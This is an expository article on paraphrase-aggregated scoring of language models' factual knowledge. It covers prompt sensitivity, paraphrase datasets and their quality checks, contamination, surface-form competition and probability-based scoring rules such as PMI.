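# Paraphrase-aggregated scoring: separating prompt sensitivity from missing factual knowledge in language models

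## Why one question wording cannot show what a model knows

Paraphrase-aggregated scoring measures which facts a language model has learned. An examiner asks for the same fact in many equivalent wordings, marks each answer, and combines the marks into one score for that fact. Most tests use only one wording of each question. This method uses many because a model can answer one wording correctly and fail on another that means the same thing.

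Suppose an examiner tests whether a model knows which city the Empire State Building is in by asking the question in five wordings. The answers here are made up, but models make all these kinds of errors in real tests.

| Wording | Answer | Mark, if the key is "New York City" |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the Empire State Building? | New York City | right |
| The Empire State Building stands in the city of ___ | New York City | right |
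| Which city is home to the Empire State Building? | NYC | wrong |
| Empire State Building, city: | Chicago | wrong |
| In what city would one find the Empire State Building? | I don't know | wrong |

A test that used only one of the last three wordings would suggest that the model lacks the fact, which is unlikely given its two right answers. The other three answers were marked wrong for different reasons. "NYC" should have been marked correct. "Chicago" is wrong, though apparently not because the model lacks the fact, and "I don't know" contains no claim about the building.

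### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so answers can vary between runs.

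The probability of a whole answer a to a question q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer, since a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three open models and kept the most probable one. It was correct 22.3% of the time, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. The difference is small, but the printed answer evidently does not fully reflect the model's probabilities.

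Tests of factual knowledge are usually closed-book, which means the model has to answer from what it learned in training, without documents or a search engine. Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Empire State Building, location, New York City). The model is given the subject and relation and has to produce the object. The wording can be a question or a cloze prompt, which is a sentence with a gap to fill.

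Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) give a real example in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They used cloze prompts to ask BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, who makes the software DirectX. BERT's most probable word was Intel for "DirectX is developed by ___", but it was Microsoft, the correct answer, for both "DirectX is created by ___" and "___ released the DirectX".

BERT gave Microsoft, the right answer, a probability of about 11% in both the "developed by" and "created by" wordings (converted from the logarithms that Jiang and colleagues report). Intel's probability fell from about 35% in the first wording to 10% in the second. Right-or-wrong scoring would therefore count BERT as knowing the fact only in the "created by" wording, although its support for the right answer was the same in both. Jiang and colleagues conclude that, lucky guesses aside, any single prompt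 gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

Stronger models have the problem too. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to reword questions in ways that keep their meaning but provoke errors. It then tested reworded versions of questions that other models had answered correctly in the original wording. On a benchmark of simple factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of these questions when given one rewording, and failed at least once on 26.0% when given five. Ordinary rephrasings would presumably cause fewer errors, since these were written to provoke them.

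As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these hidden states to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. A probe may pick up information that never reaches the output. An external score would miss that information because it uses only the model's output probabilities or the text it generates.

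### Five explanations of a wrong answer

The simplest explanation for a wrong answer is that the model lacks the fact, either because the training text did not contain it or because the model was too small to retain it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models could complete a fact when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this measure, the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model lacked 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model lacked 23%.

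When a model answers one wording of a question incorrectly, it may lack the fact, store it weakly, or store it well but fail to retrieve it from that wording. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a small model that was taught the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". It then gave the right capital for 99.5% of the tested facts when prompted with "The capital of X is", for 2.4% with "The capital of X:", and for none with "- Capital of X:". Someone testing the model with only one of these prompts could conclude that it knew nearly all of the facts or almost none. Because the model had certainly been taught the facts, their absence is an unlikely explanation for the failures. But the figures do not show whether the facts were stored too weakly for other wordings to retrieve them, or whether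 the model had never learned to give a capital in response to a prompt ending in a colon.

Results from hints are also hard to interpret. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with multi-token answers, while random or incorrect openings did not help. The fixed errors may have been failures to retrieve a stored fact. But the hint also gives away part of the answer. A model that never learned where the Empire State Building is could still guess "New York" from "New".

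A model can also be marked wrong because of the form of its answer. Many benchmarks score by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the key. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before further training on a specialised domain but was marked wrong on afterwards. In 77.3% of them the problem was the format or length of the answer, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered correct answers to 90.0% of all 300. These percentages should not be generalised to other errors, because the model had previously answered every question correctly, so few were likely to involve a missing fact.

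Finally, the model may decline to answer. How often it does so depends heavily on the instructions, as Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found with two mid-sized models. They sorted wrong answers by whether any equivalent prompt, including changes of instruction and of decoding settings, would bring out the right one:

| Outcome, as a share of wrong answers | Instructions ask only for an answer | One instruction also allows "I don't know" |
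|---|---|---|
| Some equivalent prompt brings the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| None does, and the model never expresses doubt | 36% | 4% |
| None does, and the model expresses doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |

The share of errors that some prompt could correct hardly changed. Among the remaining errors, most of those that had looked like confident falsehoods became expressions of doubt once the instructions allowed such answers.

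Rewording a question can change a model's grade even when the model is almost never right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with deterministic decoding, so random sampling could not explain any difference, and graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B was correct on 1.1% of questions in their original wording and on 0.6% by the majority grade across all wordings. The two grades differed on 21.8% of questions. Correct answers can account for at most 1.7 points of that (1.1 + 0.6), so nearly all of the difference must come from the model switching between a wrong answer and no answer, rather than from knowledge that comes and goes.

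### Rephrasing the question and rephrasing the answer

In this field, "paraphrase" can mean rewording the question ("Where is the Empire State Building?", "Which city is home to it?") or listing different strings that express the same answer ("NYC", "New York City"), called answer forms here. Gekhman and colleagues propose a definition of knowledge that treats the two separately. They pair every correct answer form with every plausible wrong answer. The score for one wording of a question is the share of pairs in which the model rates the correct answer higher, and the score for the fact is the average over all wordings.

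One of their examples shows why it helps to have both. They asked Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1%, "Volvo" 1.2%, and "Volvo Buses", the answer in the key, almost nothing. Pairing each of the two correct forms with each of the four wrong answers gives eight pairs, and the model gave the correct form the higher probability in three of them.

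Accepting more answer forms does not fix this case, since "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" together still total only about 1.2%, against 76.1%. Rewording the question might help, as "created by" did for DirectX, though nobody seems to have tried it here. Asking about "the Volvo B58 bus" would probably help, but that is more than rewording because it adds information the original question left out.

Rewording the question does not fix the "NYC" error, because the problem is in how the test scores answers. A model that answers "NYC" to fifty wordings of a question will be marked wrong fifty times. The fix is to accept both forms of the answer. If the test relies on probabilities, it must also account for surface-form competition, in which probability is split among forms of the same answer and each form scores lower.

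A change in the form of a model's answer is easy to mistake for a change in whether the model retrieved the fact. If a model outputs "NYC" for one wording and "New York City" for another, and the scoring accepts only the second, the rewording seems to have retrieved a missing fact even though both answers name the same city. An evaluator who has not accounted for equivalent answers cannot tell how much of any gain from rewording comes from retrieving more facts.

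### What a probe has to beat

This bears on the broader claim that language models contain more knowledge than their answers show. The evidence usually comes from probes. Gekhman and colleagues, for instance, found that a probe ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any external score they tried. The probe-answer gap is the difference in performance between the probe and the external scores.

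The paper's definition averages over all wordings of a question, but its experiment used only one wording per question because the computation was already heavy. Drawing 1,000 answers to each question protects well against an unlucky draw, but all 1,000 came from the same wording. If that wording was poor, the probe's advantage may mostly reflect the bad prompt.

Jiang and colleagues raised the accuracy of the larger version of BERT from 32.3% to 39.4% just by replacing the hand-written prompt for each relation with a better, automatically found one. Rephrasing alone could therefore reveal as much as a probe that beat the hand-written prompts by seven points.

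Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems available only from a model's internals may be ordinary recall that the right prompt could elicit. This is a conjecture, because they did not run probes. They also compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural rephrasings, in 104 statistical tests over 13 models, and found no significant effect of phrasing, which seems to weaken the conjecture.

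That result is weaker than it looks because the tests compared whole distributions of scores, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In Faghih and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA with the original wordings and 38.4% when each question received its majority grade across wordings, but the two grades differed on 13.9% of the questions. Some of these differences will be switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

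Still, the probe-answer gap may well persist with better prompts. The probe also used only that one wording, and a better wording could improve its ranking as much as it improves the external scores. The only way to find out is to test both with the other wordings.

The examiner first writes the wordings and checks that they all ask for the same fact, then scores the answers so that every form of the correct answer counts, and combines the scores across wordings. The examiner then rules out lucky guesses and compares the results with those of a probe. If the answers still disagree, the examiner has to determine whether the model stored the fact weakly or retrieves it unreliably.

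## Building and checking a set of rephrased questions

An examiner can produce many wordings of a question in two ways. The first is to write templates for a relation, such as "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is a [Y]-born person", and fill them with thousands of subjects. A person has to check each template only once, but a mistake in it affects every fact that uses it. The second is to reword each question separately, by hand or with a language model. This also works for questions that fit no template, but every rewording needs its own check.

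The checks matter because a rewording that asks for something slightly different can make a perfectly consistent model look inconsistent.

### Templates for whole relations

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced the template method in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. They started with one existing hand-written template for each relation and added the correct paraphrases from prompts that Jiang and colleagues had collected automatically. They then extracted more templates from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and wrote some of their own. Two more experts corrected the whole list and dropped any template they could not agree on.

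To test the result, graduate students judged whether pairs of filled-in sentences were paraphrases. They agreed with the expected label on 95.5% of 156 supposed paraphrases and 98.3% of 61 control pairs that were not paraphrases. Only one student judged each pair. Students could revise a judgment that differed from the expected label, so initial agreement was presumably lower.

ParaRel's consistency measure takes every possible pair of templates for a fact and counts how often the model gives the same answer to both. With n templates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

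consistency = pairs with the same answer ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

For example, the larger version of BERT completed "Nissan Livina Geniss is produced by ___" with Nissan, but gave Renault for both "is created by ___" and ", created by ___". These three templates form three pairs, and only one pair agrees, so consistency is 33%. The pair that agrees is also the one with the wrong answers. The measure ignores correctness, which is why Elazar and colleagues report it alongside accuracy:

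| Model | Accuracy with the original template | Consistency | Correct with every template | Correct with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% | 58.8% |
| Always the relation's most common object | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% | 23.2% |

These figures are averages over relations, and consistency varied widely between relations. BERT-large was 92% consistent on capitals but only 44% on ownership. The task was easier than ordinary question answering, because a model could choose only among objects that occur with the relation, such as cities for birthplaces. BERT-large gave matching answers just 78.7% of the time even when two templates had the same main words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order.

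The templates were not flawless, and *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) uses an improved version.

Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, used machine translation to extend ParaRel to 45 more languages, creating mParaRel. Native speakers reviewed half of the templates in 11 languages, and on average judged 16% of them wrong and amended another 20%. Correcting the templates changed the results little, so bad translations probably do not explain why the two multilingual models tested were less consistent outside English. One of them, mBERT, averaged 43% consistency over all languages, compared with 53% in English.

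Even removing the full stop at the end of each sentence changed mBERT's consistency, raising it from 46% to 51% in Chinese but lowering it from 55% to 52% in Japanese. The Japanese score was also misleadingly high, partly because the model often gave the same common but incorrect word regardless of the template.

ParaRel averages fewer than nine templates per relation, and many of them are very similar. To get more variety, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, wrote five templates for each of 41 relations, had GPT-4 rephrase each one 19 times, and filtered the results by hand, which gave 4,100 templates. Alternative names for the subjects bring the total to about 263 prompts per fact. Their BELIEF benchmarks use these prompts to measure consistency, overconfidence and how much accuracy depends on the choice of template.

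That dependence can be large. Llama 2 7B averaged 33.9% accuracy when it received only an instruction and the prompt, but its best and worst accuracies across 50,000 random selections of templates were 26 points apart. Each selection presumably used one template for a whole relation, since differences between templates would mostly average out if each of the 24,643 subject-relation pairs drew its own, and so large a gap could hardly arise. When the prompt included four solved examples in the same template, average accuracy rose to 66.2% and the gap shrank to 2.9 points. Much of the original variation may therefore have come from the model not recognising what kind of answer a template called for.

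The extra variety makes some templates less exact. One template for place of death is "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]", but people sometimes die away from home. To compare datasets, one of the researchers rated a sample of templates from each without knowing their source. ParaRel averaged 3.67 out of 4 and the new templates 3.59, but the prompts that Jiang and colleagues had collected automatically averaged only 1.54. About 60% of those did not express the relation at all. One prompt for place of work was "[X] to meet [Y]". A prompt can apparently help a model find an answer without being a paraphrase of the question, so such prompts are fine for getting answers out of a model but not for measuring consistency.

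### Rewording questions one at a time

Most benchmark questions fit no template, so researchers have to reword them individually. Language models can do this on a large scale. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model wrote five paraphrases for nearly every one of about 54,000 questions.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, applied the method to multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of every question, and the models under test answered all three wordings with the options in eight different orders. RoParQ thus separates sensitivity to wording from sensitivity to the order of the options, which single runs would mix together. Its measure, XParaCon, starts from the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of a question, averages this over questions, and takes the negative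 base-2 logarithm:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

Higher scores mean greater consistency. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.19 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.43, which correspond to average standard deviations of about 0.22 and 0.09.

Choi kept a question only if Llama 3.1 8B answered one or two of its three wordings correctly under all eight orders. This left about a third of the candidates, so the scores do not describe ordinary questions. The selection also guarantees that Llama looks inconsistent, and it had the lowest XParaCon of the ten models tested. Mistral 7B was less accurate than Llama but had a higher XParaCon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest, but it had also written a third of the wordings, which may have helped it.

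### How one pipeline checks its rewordings

For *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih and colleagues used a model to reword questions, then ran several automatic checks on each rewording.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the candidate rephrasings. Each prompt either gave one randomly chosen tip, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive voice, or asked for a tone, such as formal or casual. Without such guidance, a model tends to produce the same few rewordings.

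A filter then removed candidates that were too close to the original. It divided the number of words the two texts shared by the number of words in the shorter text, and a candidate passed only if the result was below 0.8. For example, the question "Which city is home to the Empire State Building?" has nine words. The candidate "The Empire State Building: which city is home to it?" contains all nine, so it scores 1.0 and fails. "In what city would one find the Empire State Building?" passes with a score of 0.56 because it shares only five.

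This filter tends to reject rewordings of questions that contain long names. The question "Who directed Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb?" has 15 words, 13 of them in the title. Any rewording that keeps the full title has an overlap of at least 0.87, so the filter rejects it regardless of quality. Facts about things with long names are therefore probably underrepresented in the final set.

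GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each remaining candidate asked for exactly the same thing as the original, with no conditions added or left out. Since the same model had written the candidates, it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

The last check used a smaller model that estimates whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "The building is in New York City" entails "The building is in the United States", but not the reverse. The pipeline required a score of at least 0.75 in both directions, so that neither text could contain information missing from the other. However, entailment models learn mainly from statements, and it is unclear how reliable their scores are for questions, which are neither true nor false.

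Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These figures don't measure how often the five people agreed with each other.

A small share of bad rewordings can affect many questions, because each question has several rewordings. If 3.1% of the accepted SimpleQA rewordings are bad and they are spread at random, a question with eight rewordings has a 22% chance of having at least one bad one (1 − 0.969⁸). For GSM8K, the chance is 47%. Fewer questions are affected if the bad rewordings cluster on difficult questions. A few bad rewordings would barely change average accuracy, but they could noticeably lower every-wording accuracy, because one bad rewording is enough to fail a question.

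Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter version on GSM8K, accepting a rewording only if a second model agreed. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. They conclude that their findings stand, and for weak models this looks right. But some of the apparent inconsistency of strong models disappeared. The table shows how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across all wordings:

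| Model | One judge | GPT-5 as second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Bad rewordings cause a roughly fixed amount of disagreement among a model's answers. This matters little when the model is very inconsistent, but it can be a large share of the total disagreement when the model is fairly consistent. The checks therefore have to become stricter as models improve.

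### How a rewording goes wrong

These made-up examples show three common faults:

| Original | Bad rewording | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| In which city was Albert Einstein born? | Where does Albert Einstein come from? | "Germany" is now a good answer, but the key is "Ulm" |
| Which city is home to the Empire State Building? | Which city on the Hudson River is home to the Empire State Building? | The river rules out most cities |
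| In which city did John Lennon die? | John Lennon died in ___ | "1980" is also correct |

The rephrasing in the Einstein example changes the question's granularity, or how specific the answer has to be. ParaRel and mParaRel both treat "was born in" and "is originally from" as equivalent, though many people would answer one with a city and the other with a country. Restricting the possible answers reduces this problem but does not necessarily remove it.

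The Hudson example adds a hint. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real case from an audit of 400 machine-written paraphrases. One problem said that someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them. The paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3", which does the subtraction, even though the paraphrasing model had not seen the answer. For RoParQ, Choi gave both paraphrasing models the correct answer along with the question, which makes hints more likely, but told them to change only the wording.

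The Lennon example is ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues point out that "[X] died in [Y]", a standard template for place of death, fits a year as well as a place. A model that completes it with the right year gives a correct fact about the person's death but gets no credit.

These faults all widen the gap between any-wording and every-wording accuracy, which researchers often interpret as knowledge the model has but cannot reliably use. Ambiguous wordings and changes in granularity cause good answers to be marked wrong, which lowers every-wording accuracy. Hints help models get at least one wording right, which raises any-wording accuracy.

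Neither fluency nor model size is a good guide to paraphrase quality. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), people inspected 50 paraphrases from each of three models. Nearly all were fluent, but only 62% of those by Gemma 3 27B kept the original meaning, compared with 78% for the much smaller Qwen3 4B and 96% for GPT-OSS 20B. A model can also score well on preserving meaning by barely changing the wording. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3 8B preserved the meaning 98.7% of the time, but its paraphrases were much less varied than those of DeepSeek-V3, which preserved it 96.4% of the time.

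A looser standard requires only that the answer stay the same. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used this standard for rewordings that include changes of format and stories told from the point of view of an artist or a chef. The standard catches some errors, such as replacing "8 days" with "72 hours". But two questions can share an answer without asking the same thing. The answer to both "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics?" is Paris, and a model could easily have learned one fact and not the other.

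In one example from Thakur and colleagues, a rewording turned a problem about the thickness of four books into a series of questions, and the model Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information. That reply may have been right, because the published part of the rewording contains none of the measurements. Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings.

The choice of standard has a large effect on the results. On GSM8K, the gap between any-wording and every-wording accuracy was at least 61 points for each of the eight models that Thakur and colleagues tested. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with stricter checks, found a typical gap of 20 to 24 points on the same benchmark. The two papers tested different models, and Thakur and colleagues used more wordings per question, so the standard probably explains a good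 part of the difference but cannot explain all of it.

### Which wordings end up in the set

Even equivalent wordings may not be typical of what people ask. Ideally, an examiner would draw them at random from all the ways users phrase a question, but nobody knows that distribution. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge this in their follow-up and give every accepted rewording equal weight. The average therefore reflects the wordings GPT-4.1-mini tends to write, which are probably tidier than what people type into a search box or chatbot.

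The problem is worse when someone chooses wordings for their effect on the model. Yu and colleagues rewarded their error-provoking generator first for varied rewordings that kept the meaning, and then also for wrong answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained generators of two sizes and tested both on 2,106 questions that Qwen2.5-3B had originally answered correctly. With one rewording per question, the smaller generator made the model fail on 30.4% of the questions and the larger one on 40.1%. The questions and the model were the same in both tests, so the failure rate partly measures how good the generator is at finding wordings that cause errors.

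If a test includes only questions that a model first got right, rephrasing them can only lower its score. Such a test can show whether a damaging wording exists, but not how often ordinary users would run into one. Searching for the best prompt creates the opposite bias, because that prompt gives higher accuracy than a typical wording would.

### When the model has seen the original question

The original wording of a benchmark question has often been online for years, so a model may have seen it in training and memorised the answer to that exact text. This problem, called contamination, could make the original wording easier than its paraphrases even when they all have the same meaning.

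In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy and Karmakar tested how rewording affects accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that described the main people or things instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. In law and ethics, accuracy fell by 19.8 points from the original to the indirect version.

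The evidence is weak for Reddy and Karmakar's view that the drops are a sign of memorisation. An indirect version requires the model to work out who or what the question is about before answering, so it is harder as well as reworded. Each subject had only about 17 questions, so a drop of 19.8 points amounts to three or four questions per model. Reddy and Karmakar also found STEM questions online more often than humanities questions in their web search (18.1% against 10.3%), yet accuracy fell much less in mathematics and biology than in ethics.

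The individual results have no simple explanation either. GPT-4o rose from 58.8% on the original questions to 67.7% on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 29.2% to 33.3%, but both scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options that its answers may have been misread.

If memorisation were the main reason results differ between wordings, rewording should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. Faghih and colleagues found that it also turned many wrong answers into right ones, and they warn against treating every loss as evidence of contamination. Thakur and colleagues found that strong models lose more right answers from rewording than they gain, but this is partly because they have few wrong answers to correct. A model that answers 93% of the original questions correctly can gain at most 7 points but lose up to 93.

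Comparing accuracy on the original wording with average accuracy over all wordings is more informative, because the average has no built-in tendency to fall. In the data of Faghih and colleagues, the two were close on SimpleQA, but on GSM8K the average was 3 to 6 points lower for all 13 models. Contamination could explain this. However, people rejected more of the rewordings for GSM8K than for any other dataset, and bad rewordings would also lower the average.

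## Scoring an answer that can be written in several ways

Once the wordings are ready, the examiner can score the model's answers in two ways. One is to let the model write an answer and compare it with the key. The other is to supply candidate answers and compute the probability the model gives each one. Multiple-choice tests often use the second method because it takes little compute and involves no random sampling.

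Either way, the examiner has to allow for the different forms of each answer.

### Adding up the forms or taking the best one

Suppose a model gives these made-up probabilities when asked which city the Empire State Building is in:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Boston | 0.30 |
| New York City | 0.20 |
| NYC | 0.15 |
| New York | 0.10 |

Boston is the most probable string only because the three names for New York split that city's probability, an effect called surface-form competition. Together the three names have a probability of 0.45, so answers sampled from the model would name New York more often than Boston.

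The winner therefore depends on how the examiner combines the forms:

| Rule | New York | Boston | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank single strings | 0.20 | 0.30 | Boston |
| Take the best form of each answer | 0.20 | 0.30 | Boston |
| Add up the forms of each answer | 0.45 | 0.30 | New York |

The sum is the chance that a randomly drawn answer names that city. Comparing candidates by their sums is fair only if the list of forms is about equally complete for every candidate, including the wrong ones. The four strings above cover 0.75 of the probability, and *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the remaining 0.25 "unexpressed mass". If all of it belonged to other forms of Boston, such as "Boston, Massachusetts", Boston would have 0.55 and would win instead.

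A sum can also count the same text twice. "New York City" begins with "New York", so multiplying the token probabilities for "New York" gives the probability of every answer that starts with those words. Without a token that marks the end of the answer, "New York" would score at least 0.30 (its own 0.10 plus the 0.20 for "New York City"), and the three forms would add up to at least 0.65. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which uses probabilities to judge whether claims are true, includes such an end token in its calculation.

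Taking the best form avoids double counting and needs only the most natural form of each answer. But it assumes this one form represents all of the model's support for the answer, which puts answers with several common names at a disadvantage. Gekhman and colleagues' pairwise comparison has the same weakness. Boston beats each form of New York, so New York would score zero out of three.

The number of forms limits when the two rules can disagree. If an answer has n forms, its sum is between one and n times the score of its best form. An answer that loses by its best form can therefore win by the sum only if the other answer leads by a factor of less than n. In the example, Boston leads by a factor of 1.5 and New York has three forms, so the rules can disagree.

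Length causes a separate problem. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to score lower. Length normalisation divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, n:

score(a) = log P(a | q) ÷ n

Some researchers divide by the number of characters instead. If each word is one token and every answer ends with an end token, "New York City" now scores higher than "Boston", with an average (geometric mean) probability per token of 0.67 against 0.55. "New York City" is the correct answer, but it wins partly because "York" is easy to predict after "New", and easy tokens raise the average. A wrong answer such as "Salt Lake City", with a probability of 0.10, would average 0.56 and also score higher than "Boston".

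### Correcting for how common a string is

The first well-known remedy, from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), doesn't need a list of the ways to write an answer. *Surface Form Competition* illustrates the problem with a question about what a person who wants to get into water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle, and only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option. In another example, GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switched to "Canada" when the first option was written as "U.S. of A."

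Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing the probability of each option by its probability after a neutral prompt from the same kind of task:

score(a) = P(a | question) ÷ P(a | neutral prompt)

The logarithm of this ratio is called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For the bath question, the neutral prompt was "? the answer is:". As a made-up example, suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral prompt, while "puddle" has 0.001 and 0.00005. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 200 times more likely and "puddle" only 20 times more likely, so "whirlpool bath" scores higher despite its lower probability. A neutral prompt works better than no prompt because models estimate the probability of isolated phrases very erratically.

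The argument that this removes competition rests on a symmetry:

P(a | q) ÷ P(a) = P(q | a) ÷ P(q)

P(q) is the same for every option, so ranking options by the ratio on the left gives the same order as ranking them by P(q | a), the probability of the question given the answer. The scored string is then always the question, so different forms of an answer no longer split probability between them. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates this with the question "Who barks?" and a vocabulary of three words. If "dog" and "puppy" get 0.3 each and "cat" gets 0.4, "cat" ranks first. Scored in reverse, the question might have a probability of 0.9 given "dog" and 0.4 given "cat", so "dog" ranks above "cat".

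Holtzman and colleagues tested the idea on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, by swapping the two halves of each sentence. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less likely. When either phrase came first, GPT-3 gave the bar closing a log-probability of about −12.

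They conclude that competition is the main reason raw probabilities do worse than PMI. The accuracy figures support this only weakly. If competition were lowering the accuracy of raw scoring, swapping the halves should have raised it, but accuracy rose for only four of the eight models and fell for three, including the largest version of GPT-3 (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The average gain was 0.7 points. The swapped sentences were less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

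PMI scored best or tied for best on at least 62% of the datasets for every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases. PMI adjusts for how common a phrase is, so it would remove the advantage these answers get from being common.

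### When competition can change the result

PMI can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to surface-form competition, so higher accuracy does not show how much competition there was. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) define the amount of competition directly in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. For each option, they subtract the probability of the listed form from the total probability of all the option's forms, then add up these differences over all options.

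Nobody can list every form, so this quantity is hard to compute, but it has a simple upper limit. Let M be the total probability of the listed options. Whatever the unlisted forms receive has to come from the remaining 1 − M, so

0 ≤ competition ≤ 1 − M

This also shows when competition cannot affect the result. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options,

1 − M < P(first) − P(second)

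then the first option would stay ahead even if the whole remainder belonged to the second. Wiegreffe and colleagues give an example in which "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remainder is 0.10, which could raise "puddle" to 0.45 at most. In the New York example, a test that lists only "New York City" and "Boston" leaves a remainder of 0.50 and a gap of 0.10, so there is no such guarantee.

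The limit on competition holds only if no option is the beginning of another. Otherwise, some probability is counted twice, as with "New York" and "New York City". Wiegreffe and colleagues found such pairs in at most 24 of 1,140 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU and in 5 of 500 from CommonsenseQA. Lists of answer forms will contain far more, since many short names are the beginnings of longer ones.

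One way to reduce competition is to show the model the options and have it answer with a letter. With this format and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most about 5% of the answers of the three models that had further training on instructions or tasks. But putting more probability on the listed options did not always raise accuracy. These are results for CommonsenseQA with one solved example, where guessing would score 20%:

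| Model | Probability on options, question only | Accuracy | Probability on options, lettered list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 1.6% | 57.4% | 97.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.6% | 63.5% | 98.5% | 48.3% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 9.5% | 69.0% | 99.5% | 86.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 13.6% | 71.4% | 99.9% | 79.4% |

The first two models, trained only to predict the next token, put nearly all their probability on the letters but often chose the wrong one. The other two had further training, which for FLAN-T5 included CommonsenseQA. A lettered list is a poor test of whether a model can recall a fact, because the list includes the answer.

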